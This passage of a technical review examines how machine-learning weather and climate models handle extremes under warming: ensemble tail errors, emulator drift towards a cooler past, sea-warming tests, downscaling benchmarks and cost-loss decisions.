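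The large ensemble reached far into the tail, but ERA5 values still fell outside its range too often. Ten days ahead, this happened in slightly more than 1% of cases, according to a test that repeatedly redraws the members at random. The same test would give about 0.08% for a perfect ensemble of 7,424 members, so these misses were more than ten times too common, even though the ensemble's ordinary scores were good. A small error in the average forecast for some places would be enough to cause this.

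### Letting an emulator choose what to simulate

In the PlaSim experiment, the researchers also used the emulator to guide the rare-event sampling described earlier. Although the emulator's own return periods were wrong, it was good at ranking simulations by how likely they were to produce a heatwave. With its guidance, 400 PlaSim runs gave accurate return periods up to 50,000 years, compared with only about 50 years for 400 runs without it.

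Two simpler methods did worse than the guided one. Continuing the runs that were hottest at the time made the estimated heat level off beyond return periods of about 100 years, which falsely suggested an upper limit. Fitting an extreme-value curve to 400 ordinary summers gave a range that included the right answer but was up to four times wider than the guided method's at return periods of around 10,000 years. The guided method still needs a physics-based model to run, and its return periods are only as realistic as that model's climate.

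Researchers can also steer an emulator towards rare events. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) did this with an emulator of climate-model output, looking for extreme heat and for combined heat and drought in the Pacific Northwest. With ordinary sampling, only 2 of 16 runs produced even one example of the rarest heat. Steering used less computing and gave probabilities close to those in a very large ordinary sample from an emulator. However, if the emulator makes a heatwave too rare, steering will also underestimate its probability.

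## Projecting extremes into a warmer climate

Most machine-learning models were trained on weather from 1979 to the 2010s. The world warmed by less than 1 °C in that time, so their training data contain no example of a world 3 °C warmer. Some of the local weather in such a world will resemble weather already recorded in warmer places, but the data include no day when all the oceans were 3 °C warmer at once.

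Nobody can check a projection for 2090 against observations, so researchers compare machine-learning models with physics-based climate models, which have their own errors, and with a few results from basic physics.

### What physics predicts

Warm air can hold more water vapour. The Clausius–Clapeyron equation gives the relative increase per degree:

increase per degree = *L* / (*R* × *T*²)

Here *L* is the energy needed to evaporate a kilogram of water (about 2.5 million joules), *R* is the gas constant for water vapour (461 joules per kilogram per degree) and *T* is the temperature above absolute zero. The result is about 7.3% per degree of warming at 0 °C and 6% at 25 °C, usually rounded to 7%, so air that is 3 °C warmer can hold about 22% more vapour.

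If a storm in a warmer world draws in air at the same speed and turns the same share of its vapour into rain, its rainfall rises by the same percentage as the water vapour in the air. Bouabid and colleagues therefore give 6–7% per degree as the first expectation for heavy rain. The actual increase also depends on whether the storm's updraughts strengthen or weaken, which is harder to predict. Estimates from observations are about 6–10% per degree worldwide, and one estimate for the heaviest 0.1% of days in the tropics is 6–14%. Rain records are too noisy to narrow these ranges much.

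Total rainfall grows more slowly, by about 1–3% per degree of warming, according to *ACE2-SOM* (Clark, Watt-Meyer and colleagues, 2024). This is because rain releases heat into the atmosphere, which can lose that heat only as fast as it radiates energy away. A model can therefore get the change in average rain right and still be far off on heavy rain.

For heat, the main expectation is that land warms more than the sea. If the sea surface warms by 4 °C, for example, the land should warm by more than that.

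### The pull towards a cooler past

FourCastNet and Pangu-Weather forecast winters for 2020–2025 that resembled those of 15 to 20 years earlier (see the first section). In the eastern United States, the lag was 20 to 25 years. Landsberg and Barnes compared the models with a simple forecast that repeats today's temperatures nine days later. That forecast had no lag, because today's temperatures already reflect today's climate. The learned models also started from current conditions, but within two days their forecasts had moved towards the older climate. By then, FourCastNet was on average 0.35 °C too cold over land and Pangu-Weather 0.26 °C.

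Forecasts that start from other climates are also biased towards the climate of the training years. The learned models that Rackow and colleagues tested ran too cold in a simulated 2049 and mostly too warm when they started from the cooler weather of 1955.

The effect on hot extremes is harder to determine. The cold error at nine days was mainly in the hottest forecasts, and Landsberg and Barnes suggest this is because the models were trained on too little modern heat. Temperatures as cold as the coldest tenth of 2020–2025 were two to three times as common in the training data as temperatures as hot as the hottest tenth.

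Smoothing could produce the same pattern. FourCastNet's average error at nine days was −0.45 °C. If the whole distribution shifted down by that amount and smoothing then pulled each end towards the middle by another 0.45 °C, the hot end would be 0.90 °C too cold, against 0.91 °C in the real forecasts, and the cold end would be exactly right. A shift of about 0.1 °C and smoothing of about 0.2 °C could similarly explain Pangu-Weather's errors. The drift may therefore be no worse on hot days than on others. The two errors add up for heat but partly cancel for cold, so a single forecast can underestimate heat and still have little error on cold.

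Some climate emulators also run too cold. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared simulations of 1979–2024 by eight learned models, which were given observed sea temperatures. The training data ended in 2014 for all but one model. Most of the models were too cold in 2015–2024. NeuralGCM, ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen and DLESyM followed the recent warming fairly well, although DLESyM had training data up to mid-2016. ACE2.1 (a version of ACE2), Nvidia's diffusion model cBottle, and MD-1.5, a University of Maryland model that works in monthly steps, warmed too little.

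The drift may matter less for summer heatwaves than the winter figures suggest. Landsberg and Barnes found that ACE2 has a smaller cold bias in northern summers than in northern winters, which have warmed more. Newer machine-learning ensembles also forecast record heat in 2022 slightly too often when scored against the HRES analysis, so forecasts a few days ahead don't always show the drift.

### Warming the sea by 4 °C

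A standard test in climate science is to raise the sea surface temperature by 4 °C everywhere, keep everything else the same and run the model for some decades. Henn and colleagues ran this test and a milder 2 °C version on the same learned models, using the physics-based climate model GFDL-CM4 as a comparison.

| Model | Air temperature when the sea warms |
|---|---|
| GFDL-CM4 | Rises with the sea, and by more over land |
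| NeuralGCM, DLESyM | Close to GFDL-CM4 |
| ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | Rises, but without the extra warming over land |
| ACE2.1, cBottle, MD-1.5 | Rises too little over the sea and falls over land |

Land should not cool when the sea warms, and a projection with this error would have fewer heatwaves in a warmer world. Henn and colleagues compared long-term averages, not extremes, but no plausible change in variability could offset an error of several degrees.

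The filler values some models use for sea temperature over land, where it doesn't exist, may partly explain the failure. In cBottle and MD-1.5, the filler stayed constant while the sea warmed, which gave the networks a contrast between land and sea that never occurs in the training data. But the two ArchesWeather models also used a constant filler and did not cool the land, while ACE2.1 cooled the land without using a filler. Henn and colleagues suspect that the network's design and its sensitivity to large-scale changes also matter.

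NeuralGCM's physical equations may be why it does well, although DLESyM did about as well without any. NeuralGCM still warms too little. In *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026), its near-surface air warmed by 0.86 °C for each degree of sea warming, compared with 1.05 °C in the physics-based models of CMIP6, an international set of climate simulations. With 4 °C of sea warming, the shortfall is about 0.8 °C. If the hottest day of the year in the earlier town example were too cool by the same amount, heat that comes once in 100 years in the new climate would come about once in 300 years in the model.

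Stanley-Clamp and colleagues object to tests of this kind because the sea will not warm evenly. They propose using the seasons as a stand-in for warming, which a later section covers. The objection is fair, but a model that cools the land when the sea warms evenly is unlikely to be reliable under more realistic warming.

### Why ACE2 cooled the land

In *ACE2* (2024), the version trained on the physics-based model SHiELD matched SHiELD's pattern of land warming for 1940–2020 in most regions, though it warmed Siberia and North America slightly too little. But that version cools the land when the sea warms by 4 °C.

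Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, trace the problem to the training data. Sea temperature and carbon dioxide rose together in the past, so a network can't learn from the record which of them warmed the air. The team ran ACE2 from 1979 with observed sea temperatures but carbon dioxide fixed at its 1979 level. Over so short a period, the sea largely sets the temperature of the air near the surface, so that air should still have warmed considerably. In ACE2 it warmed by only about 0.3 °C between 1980 and 2020, because the network had learned to link much of the past warming directly to carbon dioxide. Much of ACE2's atmosphere therefore stays near its historical temperature in the 4 °C test, which keeps carbon dioxide at its historical level.

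To separate the two causes, Clark and colleagues ran nine five-year simulations with SHiELD. The sea warmed by 1 °C a year, and every 30 days the carbon dioxide concentration jumped to a random value between a quarter of the recent level and 16 times that level. They then trained a new emulator on these runs and on ordinary simulations of the past and of warmer climates, using about a quarter fewer samples than for either of its predecessors. In the 4 °C test, the typical error in the emulator's pattern of warming was only 0.22 °C. It also reproduced SHiELD's change in the heaviest 0.1% of daily rain. The emulator had almost no average bias in 2012–2020, years missing from its training data, which suggests that training on examples of warmer climates can correct the cool drift.

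Confusion between carbon dioxide and sea temperature can't be the whole explanation, though. ACE2.1 received no carbon dioxide input, because Henn and colleagues feared that networks would use its steady rise to track time, yet it still predicted cooling over land. It also reproduced much less of the past warming trend than the earlier ACE2 had, which suggests that ACE2 had relied on carbon dioxide to make up for a missing response to sea temperature.

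The network's design may contribute to errors in a warmer climate. According to *Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators* (2026), ACE by default calculates the rain at each place using information from the whole globe, and it responds wrongly when something changes everywhere at once. A modified version uses only the column of air above each place. Such a network can treat a warmer column over Denmark like the Spanish columns in its training data, whereas a network that uses the whole map has not been trained on a uniformly warmer globe.

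Clark and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that ACE2's rain changed surprisingly realistically in the 4 °C test even though its warming was muted. A realistic rain response is therefore poor evidence that an emulator's heat extremes are right.

The new emulator can also become too warm. In one of four 1,000-year runs, water vapour in the stratosphere suddenly fell to almost nothing in year 506, and the global temperature then rose by 1.6 °C in about eight years, although the inputs had not changed. An extreme-value analysis that included the centuries after this jump would greatly overestimate extreme heat.

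### The 2017 Oroville storm in a warmer atmosphere

Researchers can also simulate a past storm in a warmer climate by warming the starting state of a forecast. In February 2017 an atmospheric river contributed to damage at the Oroville Dam in California, and more than 150,000 people had to evacuate. Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution*, took the state of the atmosphere two days before the storm's first peak over the dam. They raised its temperatures by the warming that 20 climate models project for 2080–2099 under high emissions. They then ran forecasts with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, the original FourCastNet and its successor SFNO, using MPAS-A, a physics-based model with a 3 km grid over California, as the reference.

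MPAS-A kept the added warmth throughout the storm. SFNO lost almost all of it within 24 hours, and FourCastNet lost most of it. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather kept the broad pattern but with less warming than MPAS-A. The models differed in the same way in the moisture that feeds the rain. At the storm's second peak, MPAS-A had about 6 kg more water vapour above each square metre around the dam than in the present climate. The increase was smaller in three of the learned models and close to zero in SFNO.

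SFNO failed because its starting state was inconsistent. Warm air takes up more room than cold air, so pressure falls to a given value at a greater height when the air below is warm. The researchers had raised the temperatures but not these heights, and SFNO's forecast followed the heights. When the researchers adjusted the heights to fit the new temperatures, SFNO's pattern of warming matched that of MPAS-A well, though the warming was still too weak over the ocean. FourCastNet also improved, but GraphCast and Pangu-Weather got worse.

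SFNO therefore lost the warming partly because of a fault in the experiment, so the result is weaker evidence of a ceiling on temperature than it first appears. Anyone who warms a starting state without adjusting the other variables may get a storm from today's climate and wrongly conclude that warming hardly matters. The adjustment is also imperfect, because for some variables it relied on another network trained on past weather.

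The learned models did better with a smaller change in climate. MPAS-A simulated 5–6% more water vapour over the dam in today's climate than in a pre-industrial one, and all the learned models except SFNO were close to that. In these forecasts, the underestimation grew with the size of the warming. The results come from one storm, and MPAS-A is only a model of what a warmer Oroville storm would be like.

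### Foundation models without an analogue

A foundation model is a large network trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. In *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts*, Agana Navarro, Wolf and colleagues (2026) tested the foundation model ClimaX alongside two simpler networks, U-Net and ConvLSTM. Each network calculated monthly temperature and rain from greenhouse gases and air pollution. The researchers trained the networks only on simulations of 1850–2014 from two physics-based climate models, then tested them on simulations up to 2100.

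ClimaX had the smallest errors, but they grew the most under high emissions. Compared with the historical data, its error was up to 8.4% larger for rain and up to 8.2% larger for temperature. The simpler networks' rain errors grew by 3.5–7.2%, while their temperature errors shrank by 3–5%.

The 8% increase in a world several degrees warmer is weak evidence about how the networks handle extremes. All three had errors on the historical data three to five times those of the best emulators. These errors may have hidden the effect of warming, which would also explain how a temperature error could shrink. The score measures the size of an error but not its direction, and monthly averages hide a single hot afternoon or cloudburst. Rain errors in millimetres also tend to grow when rain gets heavier, even if a model is no worse in relative terms. The study does show that a model's lead on past climate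 can shrink in a future one.

### Training on simulated futures

One remedy is to train on simulations of warmer climates. *ACE2-SOM* (2024) trained a version of ACE2 on SHiELD runs with carbon dioxide at the recent level, twice that level and four times that level. These runs used a slab ocean, a single well-mixed layer of water that exchanges heat with the air. The paper then tested the emulator at three times the recent level, which it had not trained on.

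In cells about 400 km wide, the heavy end of the daily rain distribution rose by about 20%, or 6% per degree of warming, in both the emulator and SHiELD. On its own 100 km grid, the emulator produced the heaviest rain, the top millionth of values, too rarely. The test was also easier than extrapolation, because three times the recent level lies between two levels in the training data.

A coarser version of SHiELD, with 400 km cells, also had about the right percentage increase in its heaviest rain. But its heaviest rain in the present climate was so light that, even after warming, it remained below the finer model's present-day level. A model can therefore get the percentage increase right and still badly underestimate future heavy rain.

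When Clark and colleagues abruptly quadrupled carbon dioxide, the slab-ocean emulator warmed far too fast. Its lower atmosphere reached its final warm state in about 90 days, while the sea was still cool, although no source of energy could have heated the air that quickly. This error would make the emulator overestimate heat in the first years after a sudden change. When carbon dioxide rose by 2% a year, which is closer to the real increase, the emulator followed SHiELD's surface temperature and average rain well.

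### Correcting a simulated future with past data

Schmidt and colleagues point out that an emulator trained on simulated futures reproduces the errors of the climate model that produced them. Bouabid and colleagues tried to remove those errors by briefly retraining the emulator on data from the past. It was unclear beforehand whether a correction learned in today's climate would still hold in a much warmer one.

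Their emulator is a diffusion model that takes the global average temperature and the day of the year and generates a map of one day's rain, temperature, humidity and wind on a 2° grid. Because it doesn't step forward in time, it can't drift, but it also can't produce a sequence of days, so it can't give the total rain over a week. The team first trained it on simulations from the coarse climate model MPI-ESM1-2-LR, covering the pre-industrial climate, the past, and futures with low and high emissions.

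To test the emulator against a known answer, they used the high-resolution climate model CESM as a stand-in for the real world. They retrained the emulator on a single CESM simulation of 1950–2015, making 2,500 small adjustments compared with about 100,000 in the first round of training. They kept the retraining short because more of it could have erased what the emulator had learned about warming. They then compared the emulator with ten CESM simulations of 2080–2100, when the simulated world was more than 3 °C warmer than in the retraining period.

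The distribution of daily rain over land closely matched CESM's, including for heavy rain, of which the coarse parent model had far too little. The table gives the increase in rain on the wettest day of the year, averaged over the tropics. The last column applies each increase to the earlier example, in which rain on wet days averages 10 mm, to show how many times as often a 100 mm day would occur after 3 °C of warming.

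| Model | Increase per °C | Frequency of a 100 mm day |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse parent model | 3% | 2.3 times |
| CESM, the target | 6.6% | 5.2 times |
| Emulator retrained on CESM's past | 7.7% | 6.5 times |

The coarse parent model's low sensitivity would cause a serious underestimate, which retraining removed. The retrained emulator overshot the target by about a sixth, making the 100 mm day about 25% too frequent in the example. All of these factors would be smaller for real rain, which has a heavier tail.

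The diffusion model itself introduces two other errors. Both before and after retraining, it occasionally generated rain far heavier than any in its training data, which would make the rarest storms too frequent or too severe. Its maps of the heaviest rain were also speckled, with neighbouring cells up to 10% too high or too low. The speckle averages out over a large region but makes the emulator unusable for single cells.

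Even after retraining, the pattern of where heavy rain increases most came largely from the coarse parent model. Local rain varies so much from year to year that 66 years of data hardly reveal a local trend, which gave the retraining little basis for correcting the pattern. If the parent model puts the largest increases in the wrong region, the emulator will overestimate heavy rain there and underestimate it elsewhere, even if its average over the tropics is right.

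### A projection that starts from ERA5

Bouabid and colleagues then retrained the original emulator on ERA5 for 1950–2015 and used it to project the real climate. In its projections, heavy tropical rain increased by 11.1% per °C of warming. In the same example, a 100 mm day would become about 12 times as frequent after 3 °C.

Over the world's land, rain that came once in ten years in 1850–1900 becomes twice as frequent at 2 °C of warming, and rain that came once in 50 years becomes four times as frequent at 3 °C. The emulator's increases are often at or above the upper end of the CMIP6 range. They exceed it mostly at high latitudes, where heavy rain is less intense to begin with, and mostly stay within it in the tropics. In western Africa, 50-year rain becomes 34 times as frequent at 4 °C, which matches the top of the CMIP6 range, while in south-western South America its frequency hardly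 changes.

The retrained emulator may overestimate extremes rather than underestimate them. It was already somewhat too sensitive in the test with CESM, and it still generates occasional excessive storms. The ERA5 trend it learned is also doubtful. Henn and colleagues note that ERA5's rain trends don't fully match those in observation-based datasets. ERA5 also draws on many more measurements for the years after the first weather satellites than for earlier years, and such changes can create false trends.

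However, 11.1% is within the 6–14% estimated from observations of heavy tropical rain. The coarse climate models that make up most of the CMIP6 range may respond too weakly, as the parent model did. Bouabid and colleagues consider the projection plausible but write that it gives no basis for trust until the method has been tested with other high-resolution models.

The emulator's uncertainty ranges do not help settle the matter. They are much narrower than those of CMIP6, but only because the emulator was trained on a single climate model. They reflect chance variation in the weather but not the possibility that the climate model is wrong. Bouabid and colleagues suggest repeating the method with several climate models, preferably ones whose pattern of heavy rain agrees with past observations.

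## Adding local detail to coarse projections

The emulator that Bouabid and colleagues corrected with past data gives one rainfall total for an area about 200 km wide, which is too coarse for a single town. Downscaling models add local detail. Because they take the large-scale warming from the coarse projection, they can't drift back towards a cooler climate over a long run, but they can still underestimate the local rise in extremes.

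### From a coarse day to a local one

The traditional tool is a regional climate model, a physics-based model that covers one region on a fine grid and takes the weather at its edges from a global model. It needs a lot of computing. Addison, Kendon and colleagues (2024) report in *Machine learning emulation of precipitation from km-scale UK regional climate simulations* that simulating 20 years with the Met Office's 2.2 km model takes six months on several hundred processors. Their machine-learning model produces 20 years of daily rain maps, on a coarser 8.8 km grid, in about 12 hours on one graphics card.

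Most learned downscaling models treat each day separately. *CORDEX-ML-Bench* (Rampal, González-Abad and colleagues, 2026) compared 40 downscaling models in a typical set-up. The input is the day's temperature, humidity, wind and pressure pattern at three heights between about 1.5 and 5.5 km, on a 16 × 16 grid of cells about 200 km wide. The network uses these 3,840 numbers to calculate the day's rain or highest temperature on a 128 × 128 grid of 10 km cells. Some versions also receive a fine map of the terrain. A network can learn in training that a humid north-westerly wind brings heavy rain to one side of New Zealand's Southern Alps and warm, dry air to the other.

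Modellers usually leave the coarse model's rain out of the input, because global models simulate rain less realistically than the winds and humidity higher up. Treating each day separately also means the network has no information about whether the past month was dry. Rampal, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Climate Downscaling in CORDEX*, warn that this may harm predictions of heatwaves made worse by dry soil.

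The training examples come either from observations, which cover only the past, or from a regional climate model, which can also simulate the future but passes its errors on to the network.

### A link that may change with warming

A network trained on observations relies on the link between coarse and local weather staying the same as the climate warms. Agana Navarro and colleagues distinguish between changes in the inputs and changes in the relationship between inputs and outputs, either of which can cause problems.

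If air 1.5 km above an Alpine valley never exceeded 20 °C in the training data, the network has to extrapolate on a future day when it reaches 23 °C, even if the valley still responds to the air above it as before. The network can also be wrong at temperatures that were common in the training data. If air at 8 °C used to lie above snow-covered slopes in April and the snow has gone, the valley below will be warmer than it used to be under the same air. A network that receives only the weather higher up has no information about the snow, so its forecast will be too cold.

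### Using a simulation as the truth

In a perfect-model test, researchers treat a regional climate simulation as if it were the real world, much as Bouabid and colleagues did with the climate model CESM:

1. They average the simulation's fine maps of the weather higher up onto a coarse grid.
2. They train the network to recover the fine rain or temperature from those coarse maps, using only some of the simulated years.
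3. They give it the coarse maps for later, warmer years and compare its extremes with the simulated ones.

Making the input by averaging the regional simulation, rather than taking it from the global model that drives the simulation, keeps the two sets of maps aligned. Addison and colleagues point out that on the same day, a global model may have a front over western Britain while the regional model has it over the east.

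The test covers both kinds of change only as far as the regional model simulates them. If that model simulates too little snowmelt, a network can pass and still be wrong about the real Alps. The test is also easier than real use, where the coarse maps come from a global model with its own errors.

### How much of the rise the models recover

The benchmark covered the European Alps, Southern Africa and New Zealand. Participants trained each model twice, once on 1961–1980 alone and once with 2080–2099 from a high-emissions simulation added. They did not receive the correct answers for the test years. The table shows the change in the average hottest and wettest day of the year between 1981–2000 and 2041–2060.

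| Extreme | Simulated rise (Alps, Southern Africa, New Zealand) | Most models trained on the past only | Most models trained on past and future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hottest day of the year | 2.3, 2.7 and 2.3 °C | 1.5–2.0 °C | Within 0.1–0.3 °C of the simulation |
| Wettest day of the year | 7.5%, 18.2% and 18.5% | 2–8% | About 5 percentage points higher, usually still too low |

The models trained on the past typically underestimated heat by 0.3–0.8 °C. In the earlier example of a town whose hottest day varies by 2 °C from year to year, an underestimate of 0.5 °C means that heat that comes once in 100 years in the new climate comes only once in about 200 years in the model. The underestimate for rain is larger and has a bigger effect. If wet days average 10 mm, as in the earlier example, and all amounts rise by 18%, a 100 mm day becomes 4.6 times as frequent. If amounts rise by only 5%,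 it becomes 1.6 times as frequent.

Training on future climate data as well nearly removed the problem for heat, probably because weather higher in the atmosphere largely determines a day's highest temperature. Heavy rain depends more on small storms that the coarse maps don't show. But the second round of training also used twice as much data (40 years instead of 20), so some of the improvement may come from having more examples. The test years also lie between the two training periods, so the model was interpolating, and the results are little evidence of how it would perform in a world warmer than the one in its training data.

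Training on the past made the test harder than it would be in practice, since a network trained on observations would normally learn from more recent, warmer decades. But the shortfall was even larger for 2080–2099.

Models that scored well on past weather could still make these errors. Among the models trained only on the past, some that ranked high on temperature for 1981–2000 ranked low for 2041–2060, and vice versa. The rankings for rain were more stable, but they left out the increase in rainfall on the wettest day, so their stability doesn't mean the rain projections were good.

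### Regression networks and generative ones

A regression network gives one map for each coarse input. If it was trained on squared error, it averages over the possible maps, which lowers the peaks, as in a single forecast. A generative model produces many maps for the same input. Some of the models in the benchmark use diffusion. Others are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes maps and a second learns to tell them from real ones, which pushes the first to make more realistic maps.

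In *On the Extrapolation of Generative Adversarial Networks for downscaling precipitation extremes*, Rampal, Gibson and colleagues (2024) tested a GAN built on top of a regression network. The regression network predicts the part of the rain that the coarse weather determines, and the GAN adds a random remainder. They looked at the 99.5th percentile of daily rain, which a place exceeds at most about twice a year. In the regional simulations, this amount rose by about 5.8% per degree of warming by the end of the century. The last column of the table applies each rise to the rain example, after 3 °C of warming.

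| Source of the rain | Share of the simulated rise | Rise per °C | Frequency of a 100 mm day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional simulations | 100% | 5.8% | 4.4 times |
| GAN, trained on a future climate | 97% | 5.6% | 4.2 times |
| GAN, trained on the past only | 77% | 4.5% | 3.3 times |
| Regression network, trained on a future climate | 65% | 3.8% | 2.8 times |

The GAN trained only on the past climate did better than the regression network trained on the future one. The regression network's percentage rise was too low, so it must have lost a larger share of the heavy rain in the warmer climate, perhaps because more of that rain fell in small storms that the coarse weather only partly determines. If smoothing had cut the heaviest rain by the same share in both climates, say 30%, the percentage rise would still have been right.

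A similar GAN in the benchmark, also trained only on the past, underestimated the increase in rainfall on the wettest day in the Alps (6.4%, against 7.5% in the simulations) and New Zealand (13.0% against 18.5%), but overestimated it in Southern Africa (23.3% against 18.2%). Its training penalized errors in the most intense rain, which, according to *An intercomparison of generative machine learning methods for downscaling precipitation* (2025), makes predictions of extremes significantly more accurate.

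The GAN succeeded with rain but not with heat. One version, trained on both past and future climate and given the terrain map, projected only 1.4 °C of warming for New Zealand's hottest day, instead of 2.3 °C. For temperature in general, regression networks did about as well as generative models, because temperature varies smoothly and the coarse maps determine more of its local detail than they do for rain.

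### Kilometre-scale rain over England and Wales

Addison and colleagues trained a diffusion model to turn 60 km weather maps into daily rain on an 8.8 km grid, using the Met Office's 2.2 km simulations as the target. These simulations cover 1981–2000, 2021–2040 and 2061–2080 under high emissions, with 12 versions of each period, or 720 years in all. They trained the model on 504 of those years, drawn from all three periods, so it didn't have to extrapolate to a warmer climate.

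Over the 108 test years, the diffusion model closely matched the simulation's frequency of each daily rain amount up to more than 200 mm. A regression network trained on squared error produced amounts above about 30 mm too rarely. But the diffusion model reproduced the change in heavy rain from the first period to the last less well, even though it had trained on both periods. In the test shown here, its input came from the global model, as it would in practice.

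| Daily rain amount | Simulated change | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Passed about once a winter | +23.8% | +15.7% |
| Passed about once in 11 winters | +28.3% | +20.1% |
| Passed about once a summer | −7.0% | −11.9% |
| Passed about once in 11 summers | +12.5% | +1.5% |

The diffusion model recovered about 70% of the rise in the rarer winter rainfall amount but only 12% of the rise in the summer one. In the 2.2 km simulation, British summers become about 40% drier while the heaviest downpours get heavier. The diffusion model reproduced the drying almost exactly but missed most of the intensification. It came closer when given averaged maps from the simulation as input, but its summer changes were still too small.

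Addison and colleagues suggest this happens because rain differs far more from one day to the next than between the climates of 2000 and 2080, so a network trained to get individual days right gains little from getting the long-term change exactly right. They propose giving that change more weight in training.

They also compared return levels for London and Lancaster. At return periods of one and about ten years, the diffusion model's estimates were mostly between 10% too low and 5% too high when it used the averaged maps. At 108 years, most of its estimates were between 27% too low and 23% too high. A 108-year level from 108 years of data depends on a single day, so this range gives little information about any bias. The return levels combine all three periods, so they don't test the rise with warming.

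### Diffusion against a regression network built for heavy rain

Comparing diffusion with a regression network trained on squared error may overstate diffusion's advantage. Legasa, Doury and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Climate Model Emulation with Diffusion Approaches*, therefore used a stronger baseline, a small regression network trained to penalise underestimating rain more than overestimating it. They also tested the diffusion model of Addison and colleagues, a two-step diffusion model that needs less computation, and a simple probabilistic network that gives each grid cell its own chance of rain and its own distribution of amounts. They trained all four on a simulation of France and north-east Spain for 1951–2100 with high emissions, then tested them on a simulation of 2005–2100 with moderate emissions, whose climate was again within the range of the training data.

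Both diffusion models reproduced the long-run distribution of rain well, though they slightly underestimated rain on the wettest days for the region as a whole. The regression network did better than its reputation suggests, with a 99th percentile of wet-day rain no more than 13% too low in 95% of cells. These figures pool the whole test period, so they don't show how much of the rise with warming each model recovered. In the benchmark, a regression network of the same family, trained only on the past, projected that rain on the wettest day in New Zealand would rise by 0.6%, whereas the simulation gave 18.5%. So penalising a network for underestimating rain evidently doesn't train it to capture how rain changes with warming.

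Legasa and colleagues then examined eight single days, generating 1,000 maps of each day with every probabilistic model. On the day with the highest rainfall in any one cell, the regression network underestimated rainfall by up to 149 mm. After averaging over blocks of nine cells, the highest of the 1,000 maps was still up to 55 mm too low for one diffusion model and 51 mm too low for the other. They conclude that diffusion models can't yet replace regional models for the most severe local storms.

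This evidence is weaker than it looks because of the forecaster's dilemma. The test period has about 35,000 days, so even with a perfect model, the simulated rain in any given cell would exceed all 1,000 maps on about 35 days. The wettest day is likely to be one of them, so a shortfall on that day doesn't show that the model makes such storms too rare in general.

### Detail the input does not support

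A coarse map can show that thunderstorms are likely somewhere in southern France, but not which valley they will hit. Generative models are designed to fill in that detail at random. Legasa and colleagues count generated weather as a fault, often called hallucination, when the coarse map rules it out. On one of their eight days, the two-step diffusion model was too wet in the south-east, where even its driest map had more rain than the simulation. On the day with the wettest single cell, some of its maps put the intense rain in the wrong place. On a day of drizzle, both diffusion models produced a wider range of patterns than the weather seemed to justify.

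The probabilistic network generates detail differently. It draws the rain for each cell separately, so a cloudburst can appear next to a dry cell. Suppose a river catchment covers nine cells, and a storm has a 10% chance of dropping 50 mm on all of them. If a model draws each cell separately with the same 10% chance, the catchment average reaches even 25 mm only about once in 1,100 tries. The model would therefore almost never produce a flood on the river, even though its rainfall statistics for each cell are correct.

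A model can also produce realistic maps with the right long-run frequencies while ignoring the coarse weather it is given. If it drew a random map from its training data each day, it would reproduce the distribution of rain in its training period exactly, but it would show no increase in rain in a warmer climate.

### Moving to other global models

Once trained, a fast downscaling model can process far more projections than a regional model. The GAN from the benchmark's organisers has processed more than 15,000 simulated years in under a day on one chip. The benchmark's top-ranked model, a relative of the diffusion model for England and Wales, would need roughly seven to fourteen months for the same task. More years reduce the role of chance in estimates of rare events, but they don't correct a model that underestimates the increase in heavy rain.

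These projections come from global models that the network has not trained on. In the CORDEX review, Rampal and colleagues report that networks trained on averaged regional maps tend to transfer better than those trained directly on a global model's output, which learn to compensate for that model's errors. They also report that a network trained on moderate emissions may perform poorly in a hotter scenario. *Generative AI-Downscaling of Large Ensembles Project Unprecedented Future Droughts* (2025) describes a GAN trained, as a precaution, on 1960–2100 data from the regional simulation whose global model warms most for a given amount of carbon dioxide, so that most other projections stay within the range of the training data.

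## How an error in the tail becomes a wrong decision

A learned model that underestimates how often extremes occur causes harm when people rely on it. If a city leaves its cooling centres closed because the forecast missed a heatwave, the consequences come within days. Errors in climate projections can take decades to notice, for example when an engineer sizes a drain for a projected 100-year rainfall that is too low and the drain later overflows too often.

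### When a forecast is worth acting on

Suppose protecting a site against flooding costs €10,000 and a flood would otherwise do €100,000 of damage. If the chance of a flood is 15%, doing nothing costs €15,000 on average, so protecting the site is cheaper. If the chance is 5%, doing nothing costs only €5,000 on average. The two options cost the same at 10%, which is the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents. *Statistical post-processing of heat index ensemble forecasts* (2020) sets out the general rule of acting when the forecast probability is higher than this cost-loss ratio.

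Now suppose the true chance is 15% but the forecast gives 8%. The owner doesn't protect the site, and the expected loss is €15,000, 50% more than the cost of protection. A forecast of 12% would also have been too low, but the owner would still have protected the site, so the error would have done no harm.

A model that halves every probability leads this owner to do nothing when the true chance of a flood is between 10% and 20%, which costs up to €10,000 more on average than protecting the site. A model that doubles every probability leads the owner to protect the site needlessly when the true chance is between 5% and 10%, which costs up to €5,000 more on average than doing nothing. A missed warning can therefore cost more than a needless one, but days with a 5–10% chance of a flood are usually more common than days with a 10–20% chance, so the needless warnings may cost just as much over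 a year.

### Rare events and cheap precautions

For the worst events, precautions usually cost far less than the damage they prevent. In an example from *GenCast*, putting relief supplies in place before extreme heat costs a twentieth of the loss if people face the heat unprepared. With that cost-loss ratio, a relief agency should act once the chance of extreme heat reaches 5%. *Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* (2023) pairs rarer events with smaller cost-loss ratios. By its measure, a forecast is worth most to users whose ratio equals the event's usual frequency. For heat that occurs on 1% of days, those users should act once the chance reaches 1%.

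Counting members in a 50-member ensemble can't give a probability between zero and 2%, so users who would act on a 1% chance have to act as soon as one member reaches the extreme. Their decisions depend on the one or two most extreme members, where a bias in the tail matters most. If only one member would have reached the extreme and the bias keeps it short, the forecast probability drops to zero and they do nothing.

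A single forecast serves these users even less well. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) measured how useful learned forecasts were for predicting the highest and lowest tenth of values at each place. One day ahead, the single forecast was useful only to users with cost-loss ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56, while the ensemble was useful for ratios between 0.01 and 0.89.

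### The better model depends on the user

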